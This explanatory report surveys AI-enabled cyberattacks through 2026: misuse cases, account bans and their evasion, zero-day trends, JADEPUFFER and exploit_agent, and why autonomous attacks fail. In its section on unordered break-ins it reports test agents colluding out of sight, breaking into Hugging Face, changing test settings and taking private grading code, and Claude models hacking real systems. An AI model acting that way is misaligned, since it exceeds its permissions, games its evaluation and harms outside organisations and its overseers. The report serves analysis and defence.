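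More autonomous attacks did not always do more damage. People directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic describes. Across all the cases, people stayed heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. Extortion may be especially hard to automate, because someone has to judge whether a victim will pay and then move the money without getting caught.

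### Has AI turned beginners into skilled attackers?

Anthropic's September report claims that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", but its cases only partly support this. GTG-20006 probably had state training and funding, and ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before these operations. These two cases are better evidence that AI makes capable attackers faster.

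A third group in the report, GTG-10007, is harder to classify. Its Chinese-speaking members, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. Their AI agents searched for new flaws in security products around the clock, and one line of work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The members confirmed several new flaws in their own tests. An undergraduate who can run such a programme has gained a great deal from AI, but these two were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company.

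Perhaps the best evidence that AI lets one person do the work of a team comes from a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. One theft involved about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist built a service that let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. In the past, a campaign this large would probably have needed several people. But the activist also built custom software, and Anthropic doesn't establish how much of that skill came from AI.

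There is some evidence that AI also helps less skilled criminals. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. But ransomware is only one part of an attack, and criminals could already buy it from each other.

None of these cases has a comparison group, so Anthropic can only estimate how much AI helped the attackers, based on the speed, scale and depth of each operation.

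### What do banned accounts tell us?

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a much larger group of attackers. They classified what each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 had used Claude for.

Most of the accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, with 67.3% using it to develop malware and about 65% to disguise malicious code. Only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but this was the strongest sign of a high-risk account and a much better one than the user's technical skill.

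Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on who the user seemed to be, how much Claude had contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of this. But they also found that users were asking for more help inside networks they had already entered, which suggests some of the change was real. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

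These percentages describe only the people Anthropic caught and banned, not attackers in general, and some kinds of misuse are easier to catch than others. Suppose 100 people use Claude to write malware and another 100 use it to write fraudulent emails. If malware is easier to recognise, Anthropic might catch 20 of the malware writers and 10 of the email writers. Two-thirds of the banned accounts would then involve malware, although only half of the attackers wrote any.

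Guru and colleagues also chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, which probably favours people who used Claude heavily. The study included only Claude users, so it can't show what share of hackers use AI. The most careful attackers may well be missing, because they run open-weight models on their own computers.

The study is more useful for comparing uses within the group. Until at least March 2026, hands-on work inside a victim's network was rare even among the people Anthropic caught, so GTG-1002 was exceptional among known Claude users.

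### Has total harm risen?

The number of zero-days that attackers have used is the clearest sign of a rise. Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

The increase looks too large to be ordinary variation. If zero-days appeared independently at a rate of 11 a month, there would be 22 or more in fewer than one month in 400. But they don't appear independently, because one group may use several in the same campaign, and a single exceptional month is weak evidence of a trend.

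In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The number didn't steadily rise, even though hackers were already using AI in those years. Something probably changed in 2026, and the timing fits the arrival of models that are much better at finding flaws.

But the count includes every zero-day attackers used, whether or not AI helped them, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other causes. There may be more attackers, or a few groups may have been unusually active. Defenders also have better tools, many of them using AI, and may be noticing attacks they would once have missed. That would raise the count even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

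People are also finding far more software flaws of every kind. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the number of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the flaws AI discovers let an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine. Defenders make many of these discoveries, and attackers use only a small fraction of all disclosed flaws. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

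Google's researchers attributed this rise to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They suggested that attackers may find it easier to use AI on flaws that are already public. About six weeks later, Google published a count of 22 zero-days in August, which fits poorly with this explanation. Investigators may have recognised some of those zero-days only after the first study.

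By contrast, *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026), from the security company Recorded Future, lists 73 high-impact flaws that organisations should fix first, 14% fewer than in July. Recorded Future and Google counted different things, so both figures can be right, but someone who saw only one could think August was either alarming or fairly quiet.

Even a perfect count of zero-days would be a poor measure of harm, because a spy might use one against a single embassy and a criminal might use another against thousands of companies. The count also misses attacks that don't need a new flaw. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins, for example, began with stolen credentials, so the theft from more than 40 corporate tenants might add nothing to Google's total.

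AI could make attacks cheaper, which is a good reason to expect more harm. Suppose a criminal could expect to make $1,000 by attacking a small dental practice, but the attack would take $3,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the practice becomes worth attacking, along with thousands of businesses like it. Anthropic expects attackers to shift in this way towards larger numbers of less valuable targets. Small businesses often don't report attacks, so much of the harm might never appear in the statistics.

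Attacks probably increased in 2026, and AI probably contributed. The British government's cyber agency has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. But nobody has shown how much of the increase AI caused, or that it has raised total losses.

### What do account bans achieve?

A ban works best against a supervised attack, because cutting off access to the model can stop the operation at once. If the attacker only asked for a piece of malware, the malware keeps working after the ban. AI's larger role has therefore given developers more power to interrupt an attack, if they notice it in time and the attacker has no other model to use.

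Attacks are difficult to notice in time. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the GTG-1002 operation and banned accounts as it found them, but by then the group had already got into several organisations. There was evidence that the group had also handed its access to other teams, who could continue spying without Claude. Banning accounts also does not erase GTG-10007's knowledge of the flaws it found or recover the drone software that GTG-20006 stole.

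Attackers can also come back under another name. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes services that give hackers anonymous access to leading models and automatically replace accounts that companies shut down. Other attackers steal API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a paid AI service. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Using a stolen key hides the attack among a real customer's activity and leaves the customer with the bill. The developer can disable the key, but that also cuts off the customer's own software until the customer replaces the key.

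Attackers can avoid bans altogether by using open-weight models. A Chinese-linked group that attacked US medical facilities ran its own model on cloud systems it had broken into, ITPro reports, so no AI company could see what the group asked the model or switch it off. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, says attackers can use open models that are similarly capable and cheaper, though they may be harder to set up. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the disagreement over whether to restrict such models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said governments may need to do so, while others argue that the models help defenders more than attackers. The AI company Hugging Face, for example, turned to an open-weight model during an attack in July because a closed model had refused to help with its defence.

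Bans are still worthwhile because they slow attackers down, and an attacker who loses access halfway through a break-in may not get a second chance. Investigators can also find victims who didn't know about the theft, and Anthropic shares what it learns with other companies and the authorities. Outsiders could judge the effect of bans much better if developers published how long each operation had run before the ban and how many banned users returned.

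## Why were fully autonomous cyberattacks judged limited in early 2026?

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report concluded that AI could help at many stages of a cyberattack but could not reliably carry out a long attack without people. Tests of models from 2023 to 2025 supported this. The tests did not rule out an unattended attack, and one of the studies behind the judgement contained strong evidence that one was possible in a laboratory.

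### What the judgement was

Bengio and colleagues wrote in the summary of their chapter on cyberattacks that AI systems "cannot yet execute them autonomously". Later in the chapter, they wrote that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". They also noted that nobody had reported AI carrying out an attack from start to finish in the real world. The first statement is the strongest, because a system that succeeds one time in five is unreliable but can still carry out an attack.

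AI was good at parts of a cyberattack, but its skill was uneven. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Another system placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high school students but solved none of the puzzles in a professional one.

People therefore still planned most operations, broke them into smaller tasks and stepped in when the AI made mistakes. The most autonomous real attack Bengio and colleagues cited was GTG-1002, the spying operation in which Claude did most of the hands-on work and people made the important decisions.

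### How the models failed

Bengio and colleagues gave three examples of failures: AI systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the operation's state, and failed to recover from simple errors. They cited three academic papers and Anthropic's tests of its Claude 4 models.

The clearest evidence on irrelevant commands comes from *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI systems attacking simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers. In the best existing type of system, between 47% and 90% of commands did nothing to advance the attack, depending on the model and network. Another system tried to cover its tracks on the attacker's own computer.

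Earlier chatbots had the same problem. *PentestGPT* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, with a person typing in whatever the chatbot recommended. The most common unnecessary suggestion, made 235 times, was to guess passwords by trying huge numbers of them. Such commands waste time and, on a defended network, give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

The chatbots tested in *PentestGPT* also tended to concentrate on the latest problem and forget earlier discoveries. An attacker has to remember which computers they have reached and which passwords they have found, because a password from one computer may open another an hour later. Lost context was the most common cause of failure in the 195 failed attempts the paper examined, recorded 74 times.

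Those models could take in only a small amount of text at once. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) reports that typical models could take in roughly ten times as much by 2024. That did not solve the problem, because a model can overlook a clue even in text it has taken in. In one of Singer and colleagues' tests, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file locations. Lost context was also the main cause of failure in *VulnBot* (2025), which analysed 220 experiments with open-weight models.

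Irregular, the security firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra, gives an example of failed recovery in *From Scripts to Strategy*, its report on the Claude 4 models. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to save a file in a folder that did not exist. It identified the problem and created the folder, but then it abandoned its plan and tried something completely different, when it only needed to save the file again.

Other tests found similar behaviour. In *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), models kept issuing faulty commands even when they had feedback that could have corrected them. Singer and colleagues found that models used the wrong commands in 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks. They point out that one such mistake can have large consequences, because an AI that fails to get into a computer never discovers what it could have reached from there.

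Models were improving quickly, though. On one multi-step web challenge, Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in less than 1% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 4 succeeded in well over half. Irregular found that Opus 4 was also better at changing its approach when it got stuck. But Opus 4 solved only two of the four network challenges that Anthropic considered closest to real operations, and Sonnet 4 solved one. Later in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes identified a correct solution but never tried it, according to Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*.

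### How small errors add up

A model can be good at every step of an attack and still usually fail to complete it. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, about as many as an attack on AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, and the model succeeds at each step 95% of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, the chance of completing it is 0.95 to the 30th power, or about 21%. If the model succeeds at each step 99% of the time, the chance rises to about 74%.

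If the model detects every failed step and retries it once with the same 95% chance of success, both attempts fail only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds about 93% of the time.

The table shows the chance of completing all 30 steps.

| Success rate per attempt at a step | No retries | Half of failures noticed and retried once | Every failure noticed and retried once |
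|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 18% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% | 45% | 93% |
| 99% | 74% | 86% | 99.7% |

Error recovery can matter more than raw skill in a long attack. A model that succeeds 90% of the time and retries each failure once does as well as one that succeeds 99% of the time and never retries. But retrying depends on detecting the failure, which Claude often didn't do during the GTG-1002 campaign, when it reported passwords that did not work.

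Several of these assumptions overstate the AI's chances of success. A second attempt is usually less likely to succeed than the first, because a model that has misunderstood the network will probably make the same mistake again. Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of 29 steps but only 20% of the time on the last, it completes the attack about 15% of the time without retries.

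A failed attempt on a real network can also lock an account or crash a server, which may permanently close off that route. Happe warns that repeated attempts may trigger detection too. The 93% figure is therefore probably far too high for a network with good defenders.

Other assumptions make the AI look worse than it is. The calculation assumes there is only one route through the network, when there may be several, and Happe notes that the same AI system often finds different routes on different runs. A criminal may also not care which organisation they break into. If they launched an attack with a 21% chance of success against 100 similar companies, they could expect to break into about 21 of them. An unreliable system can therefore do a lot of harm if attempts are cheap.

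### Unreported, absent or impossible?

The evidence available to Bengio and colleagues supported the claim that nobody had seen a fully autonomous cyberattack. It gave some support to the claim that none had happened, at least in the weaker form that such attacks were rare. It contradicted the claim that AI cannot carry one out under any conditions.

A fully autonomous attack could easily have gone unrecognised as such. Investigators who examine a victim's computers can see what the attacker did, but they often can't tell whether a person approved each step. An AI company might be able to tell from the user's requests, but not if the attacker ran an open-weight model.

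Suppose that each unattended attack had a 10% chance of being recognised and publicly reported. The chance that every attack went unreported would be about 12% if there had been 20 attacks, and about 73% if there had been three. The lack of reports was therefore fairly good evidence against a large number of unattended attacks, but weak evidence against a few. The true chance of detection is unknown, and a lower one would make the lack of reports even weaker evidence.

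The best evidence that AI could attack a network on its own comes from Singer and colleagues. Using Claude Sonnet 4, the best existing type of system reached at least one important target in only 3 of 40 test networks. After the researchers redesigned the software around the model, the new system did so in 37. The successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 each in AI fees.

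The model was the same in both cases, so much of the earlier failure came from the software around it. With the new software, smaller, weaker models also succeeded in most of the networks. Bengio and colleagues cited an earlier version of this paper both as evidence of the failures and as evidence that AI could probe networks independently in a laboratory.

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, had also built an AI system that, without human help, took over accounts in a realistic simulation of a company network. Their system started inside the network, as if an attacker had already broken in, so it did not cover the whole attack chain.

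Neither result shows that AI could reliably attack a real company. Singer and colleagues' networks had no defenders, and the attacks relied on publicly known flaws. The system reached a target in 37 of 40 networks, but that figure doesn't show how often a single attempt worked. Still, these studies show that AI could carry out a multi-stage attack, so its limitation was better described as unreliability than inability.

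The evidence was also going out of date quickly. Anthropic's tests of the Claude 4 models dated from May 2025, nine months before the International AI Safety Report came out. At the pace AISI had measured, the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete would have almost quadrupled in those nine months. AISI reported its results for Claude Mythos Preview two months after the report came out.

The older findings still applied as models improved. *MazeRunner* (2026), published in August, lists forgetting clues and giving up too early among the main ways AI hacking systems fail. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), published in November, found that the design of the whole system affects how well it performs and how it fails, even when the model stays the same. A judgement about what AI can do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the model and the software around it.

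### Too cautious or too alarmed?

Some security specialists accepted the judgement but warned against taking much comfort from it. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk" because AI already lets attackers do more with less expertise, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review* treats the limits on autonomy as good news, but points out that semi-autonomous attacks are already real. Both warnings are justified, because a person's involvement in an attack does little to reduce the harm to its victim.

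Before the International AI Safety Report came out, others had already argued that people were exaggerating what AI could do, including security experts who doubted Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. The International AI Safety Report used that account for its example of a mostly automated attack. If the doubters were right, the example was too alarming, but the laboratory results would still stand because they don't depend on what happened in GTG-1002.

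The judgement may also have been too cautious about the near future. In July 2025, Happe predicted that people would hand AI increasingly complex tasks until it carried out multi-step attacks by itself. Academic prototypes were already doing this, and the main obstacle was reliability.

Earlier forecasts had underestimated AI's progress. According to Happe, Mirsky and colleagues concluded in a review first released in 2021 that AI was not mature enough to carry out attacks without human supervision. They did not expect AI to be able to adapt to a complex company network in the near future. Less than four years later, Happe and Cito's prototype was taking over accounts in a simulation of such a network. Bengio and colleagues described what AI could do at the time and did not predict when unattended attacks might become practical.

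## Which attacks have since run without people, and what limited them?

In at least two criminal attacks reported since February 2026, AI appears to have worked without human help from launch to result. One destroyed an organisation's databases in a bungled extortion attempt, and the other stole data, apparently from French websites. In both, people chose the attack's purpose, and the AI relied on publicly known flaws. During tests, AI agents have also broken into real companies that nobody had told them to attack.

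### The JADEPUFFER ransomware attack

On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig announced what it believed was the first documented ransomware attack run by AI from start to finish. It called the attacker JADEPUFFER. According to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the AI first broke into an internet-facing server that ran software for building AI applications. It searched that server for passwords and keys, then used the server to attack its real target, a database server at an organisation Sysdig has not named. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It also deleted whole databases.

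The evidence that AI was running the attack is strong. The code was full of comments explaining each step, such as which databases were most valuable, and people rarely write such notes in code they will use once. When a login failed, the AI worked out why and sent a fix 31 seconds later. It sent more than 600 pieces of code, and Clark describes several other repairs, each fitted to a particular failure. An ordinary program can act just as fast, but it can only fix problems its author foresaw.

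The AI also acted on text that someone had planted for it to read. This suggests that the first server was a decoy, a machine that researchers leave exposed to watch attackers, which would explain how Sysdig recorded the attack in such detail. Sysdig followed the attack on the database from the code that the AI sent through the first server, so exactly what happened in the database is less clear.

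A person did more of the work than the announcement suggested. Clark later explained that a person had set up the infrastructure, chosen the victim and found the first login details, according to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, complained that many reports had overlooked this person. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes his warning that people might wrongly conclude that AI was choosing its own victims.

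None of this rules out an unattended attack, because a person can prepare as much as they like as long as they do nothing after the launch. The AI logged in to the database with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it find. The attack was supervised if the person supplied that password partway through, and probably unattended if the password was in the original instructions. Sysdig can't tell which happened because it never saw those instructions.

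The attack did serious damage but may well have earned the attacker nothing. The AI created a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, and the AI may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also works and has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, so the attacker may control it.

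Clark argues that anyone who can afford to run an agent can now run a ransomware attack. Walton attributed the same mistakes to an amateur. Both views can be right. AI probably let an unskilled person do damage that once required skill, but the person didn't know enough to notice that the AI had discarded the encryption key.

The attacker soon corrected that mistake. Sysdig reported on 20 July that the same attacker had returned to the first server with purpose-built ransomware that would let the attacker unlock the files after payment. According to *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), the ransomware could lock about 180 kinds of file, including trained AI models, which typically cost between $75,000 and $500,000 each to rebuild. When the AI had trouble delivering the ransomware, it wrote a working solution in less than five and a half minutes. If the server was a decoy, this second attack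 hurt nobody, but labels in the code suggested that the attacker was tracking several targets.

Most of what is known about JADEPUFFER comes from Sysdig, as WatchGuard's *Ransomware* points out. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, but it also published technical traces that other companies can look for on their own systems. Critics had faulted Anthropic for not publishing such traces for GTG-1002.

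### Three campaigns against Japan

In October 2026, TrendAI, the business security arm of Trend Micro, analysed three sets of servers that attackers had left exposed on the internet. The attackers had used the servers against organisations in Japan and had relied on AI to very different degrees.

The most automated of these campaigns divided the work among 44 AI agents, which could handle every stage from finding a weakness to stealing data. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the agents checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses within a short period in October, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format. The shared format is good evidence that the platform ran the process by itself, but it doesn't establish that the platform broke into all 19, and the article mentions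 no theft from them.

The clearest theft came from another campaign, in which a person led the attack and used AI to speed up the planning and write tools. The attacker stole land records, login details and email data from a mapping server that still had its default password. In the remaining campaign, an experienced attacker apparently used AI only to write tools.

These campaigns were part of a larger wave of attacks. Investigators had already found ARTEX, an AI tool designed for security testing, on servers used against Japanese companies. eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that investigators identified eight companies that had disclosed breaches.

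In November, Japan's computer emergency response centre said it had found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October. Most hosted tools such as ARTEX and seemed to be searching for flaws and trying to steal configuration files, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). The number of servers is a poor guide to the number of attackers or victims, because one person can rent dozens of servers and many searches find nothing. It also doesn't show how often people intervened.

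### Google's exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a system it called exploit_agent, which investigators had found on another exposed server. The system watches for security updates to widely used web software, works out which flaw each update fixes, writes code to exploit it, and launches the attack. It doesn't need a person's approval for any of these steps. A small website whose owner installs updates once a month may be open to attack for weeks.

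The server also held stolen data that pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. This is good evidence that the attackers used the system on real targets. But it also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing backdoors, so some of the data may have come from more ordinary attacks. Otto doesn't say how many victims there were or what the attackers did with the data, so the damage is hard to judge.

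People still had to set up the system and give it access to AI models, and they presumably decided what kind of website to attack. Google named no group or government but described them as Russian-speaking. It based this on comments in the system's files, including an instruction to enter API keys "right here, not in the chat", according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. That instruction sounds like an AI assistant talking to its user, so AI may have helped to build the system as well as run it.

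### How could both be first?

Sysdig and Google claimed different firsts. Sysdig described JADEPUFFER as the first extortion attack that AI had carried out from break-in to ransom note. Google described exploit_agent as the first case of attackers automating both the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. Neither attack fits the other company's description, because JADEPUFFER used flaws that other people had already documented and there is no report that exploit_agent demanded a ransom.

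Otto reports that Google's analysts also believe this was the first cyberattack of any kind that AI ran from end to end. That claim is harder to reconcile with Sysdig's. Google had said in September, two months after Sysdig's announcement, that it had not observed any fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets. Either it didn't count JADEPUFFER as fully autonomous, perhaps because a person had supplied the first login details, or it was referring only to attacks its own investigators had seen.

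The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) used the more cautious description "one of the first". There may well have been earlier unattended attacks that nobody recognised, perhaps including the six-hour credential theft that Google described in September.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

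The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers. They changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot".

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, where programmers download code for their own software. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks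 recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

These incidents are some of the best evidence that AI can break into real systems without a person directing it. Investigators could study the agents' behaviour directly, whereas Sysdig and Google had to infer what happened from what the attackers left behind.

They are weaker evidence of what criminals can do now. A developer can run its strongest models without the safeguards its customers face, and few criminals could pay to run hundreds of agents at once. But these advantages may not last, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Criminals are also trying to steal computing power. JADEPUFFER searched its first server for API keys to AI services, and one aim of the person-led campaign against Japan was to get cheap access to AI models by attacking the services that run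 them.

Walton stressed that a person was behind JADEPUFFER and could be held accountable. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there is no such person to prosecute in that case. California has instead sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in November.

### What still limits unattended attacks?

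Unattended attacks are easy to notice if someone is watching the network. Google said that they leave a noisy trail, which for now makes the systems behind them easier to detect, and JADEPUFFER's code even contained explanations of what it was meant to do. But even a good security team may not have time to react. Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of Salt Security, told ITPro that the time between the first warning and serious damage is "now measured in seconds, not hours". That is probably an exaggeration, since JADEPUFFER spent about eight minutes on one stage alone, but few security teams can investigate and stop an attack within minutes.

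The known attackers may also have been less careful than most, since more careful ones would be harder to find. Sysdig probably caught JADEPUFFER on a decoy system, and investigators found exploit_agent and the three campaigns against Japan because the attackers had left their own servers exposed.

The criminal attacks also relied heavily on known flaws and badly configured systems. JADEPUFFER got into its first server through a flaw that the US government had listed as exploited since May 2025, and attacked the database using another flaw from 2021. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) finds that attackers in Japan still get in through outdated, exposed systems and configuration mistakes. Installing updates and changing default passwords would therefore have prevented much of this.

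Organisations now have less time to install those updates. In late August, attackers exploited two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut's printer management software. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers used AI to write working attack code. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that probably also used AI-written code hit hundreds of organisations, Riley reports. At one of them, the attackers gained full control of the network within minutes.

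Attackers may also rely on known flaws by choice, because a published fix gives the AI a limited amount of code to examine, as Google points out. As long as many organisations are slow to update, attackers have little reason to try anything harder.

Much of the attack code that AI writes doesn't work. Two flaws in PHP, software that runs many websites, were fixed on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Broken code is less of an obstacle for an agent that can test it and try again, as JADEPUFFER did when its login failed. Earlier models often failed to recover from simple errors like this. JADEPUFFER did worse with mistakes that produced no error message, such as failing to save the encryption key.

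People still set the purpose of every criminal attack described here, but one person can now direct attacks on many organisations. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents to target organisations, including Taiwan's emergency services, in 11 countries. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that AI can also attack a target that no person chose. Criminals will probably keep choosing their targets, because they want something specific from an attack.

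State-backed hackers have even more reason to stay involved. Robert McArdle, TrendAI's director of cybercrime research, describes AI as "a teammate embedded in the operation itself". Some of their attacks were still hands-on in the first half of 2026. Trend Micro's *TrendAI Reports Nation State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026) reports that Iran-aligned hackers tampered with fuel-tank gauges at US sites.

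People also seem to handle the money, as they did in supervised attacks. None of these cases shows AI collecting a ransom or laundering it. JADEPUFFER's ransom note gave an email address, and someone had to answer the emails, confirm the payment and send the key. Relying on people for this limits the criminal's profit much more than the victim's loss. JADEPUFFER's victim lost its records whether or not the attacker could collect, and spies and vandals don't need a ransom.

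### Why a 1% success rate can be enough

If an AI system has a 1% chance of breaking into any one organisation, a criminal who launches it against 500 can expect about five break-ins. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Singer and colleagues' successful laboratory attacks cost no more than $15 each in AI fees. At $15 each, 500 attempts would cost $7,500, or $1,500 per expected break-in.

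The same system would be almost useless to a spy who needed to get into one particular embassy, because a single attempt would fail 99% of the time. The table shows the chance of at least one break-in for different success rates and numbers of targets. One row uses 19 targets, the number of organisations that the 44 agents are known to have checked.

| Number of targets | 0.1% chance per target | 1% chance per target | 5% chance per target |
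|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 19 | 2% | 17% | 62% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Real attempts are not fully independent, especially when they all use the same flaw. Suppose the AI's attack code works in only one campaign out of ten, but then gets into 10% of the targets. Campaigns against 500 targets each would still average five break-ins, but nine out of ten would get none and the tenth would get about 50. Defenders would see long quiet periods, when they could easily underestimate the danger, followed by a sudden wave of break-ins.

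Repeated attempts can also make an unreliable system dangerous to a single target. If 700 agents, the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, each had an independent 1% chance of getting in, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, because the agents face the same defences, but agents that share what they learn can improve each other's chances.

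### How much of the February judgement survives?

The International AI Safety Report's statement that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously is out of date. If Google's account is right, exploit_agent attacked real websites autonomously. JADEPUFFER probably also acted autonomously, unless a person supplied the database password partway through. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that AI can break into real systems even when nobody intends it to.

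The report's more careful statement, that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks, has held up better for the AI systems that criminals are known to use. Their known successes were mostly against targets that were neglected or out of date. Nobody knows how often these attacks fail, because a failed attack may leave little for investigators to find. JADEPUFFER's operator, for example, may have tried dozens of other organisations without success.

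Even the claim about reliability is now doubtful for the best models, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated network on every attempt. But no security team was defending that network, so the February judgement may still hold for organisations whose staff actively watch for intruders.

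## Do AI models match experts on questions about dangerous biology?

The best AI models now score higher on written questions about practical virology than any of the specialists who took the same test. AI helps people write better plans for difficult biological work, but the plans in published trials still contained mistakes that would have made them fail. Developers have added safeguards to several models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

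### The Virology Capabilities Test

A public exam on making biological weapons would help anyone who wanted to make them. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, therefore based its Virology Capabilities Test on standard laboratory methods that scientists use in useful research but that someone could also misuse. It left out a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous.

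SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test for which 68 virologists, with an average of almost six years' research experience, wrote more than 500 questions based on their own work. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Researchers usually learn such things from colleagues rather than from textbooks. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

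Virology is a broad field, so SecureBio tested each expert only on the areas they had named as their strengths. The experts still averaged 22.1%. In the first results, from 2025, OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered.

The scoring partly explains why specialists did so badly on their own subjects. In the multiple-choice format, test-takers must select all the correct answers, so someone with partial knowledge can score zero. Suppose a question has four statements. Someone who judges 70% of statements correctly will get the whole question right about 24% of the time, while someone who judges 85% correctly will do so about 52% of the time. A modest difference in knowledge can therefore produce a large difference in scores.

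The correct answers also reflect a consensus among several virologists, and an individual virologist may have learned different methods. SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data contain the views of many specialists. The test therefore shows that a model can beat one expert, but a laboratory team discussing the problem might do much better.

| Test-taker | Score | Share of experts beaten | Who reported the score |
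|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, on their own areas | 22.1% | – | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | Not given | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 58% | Not given | Anthropic |

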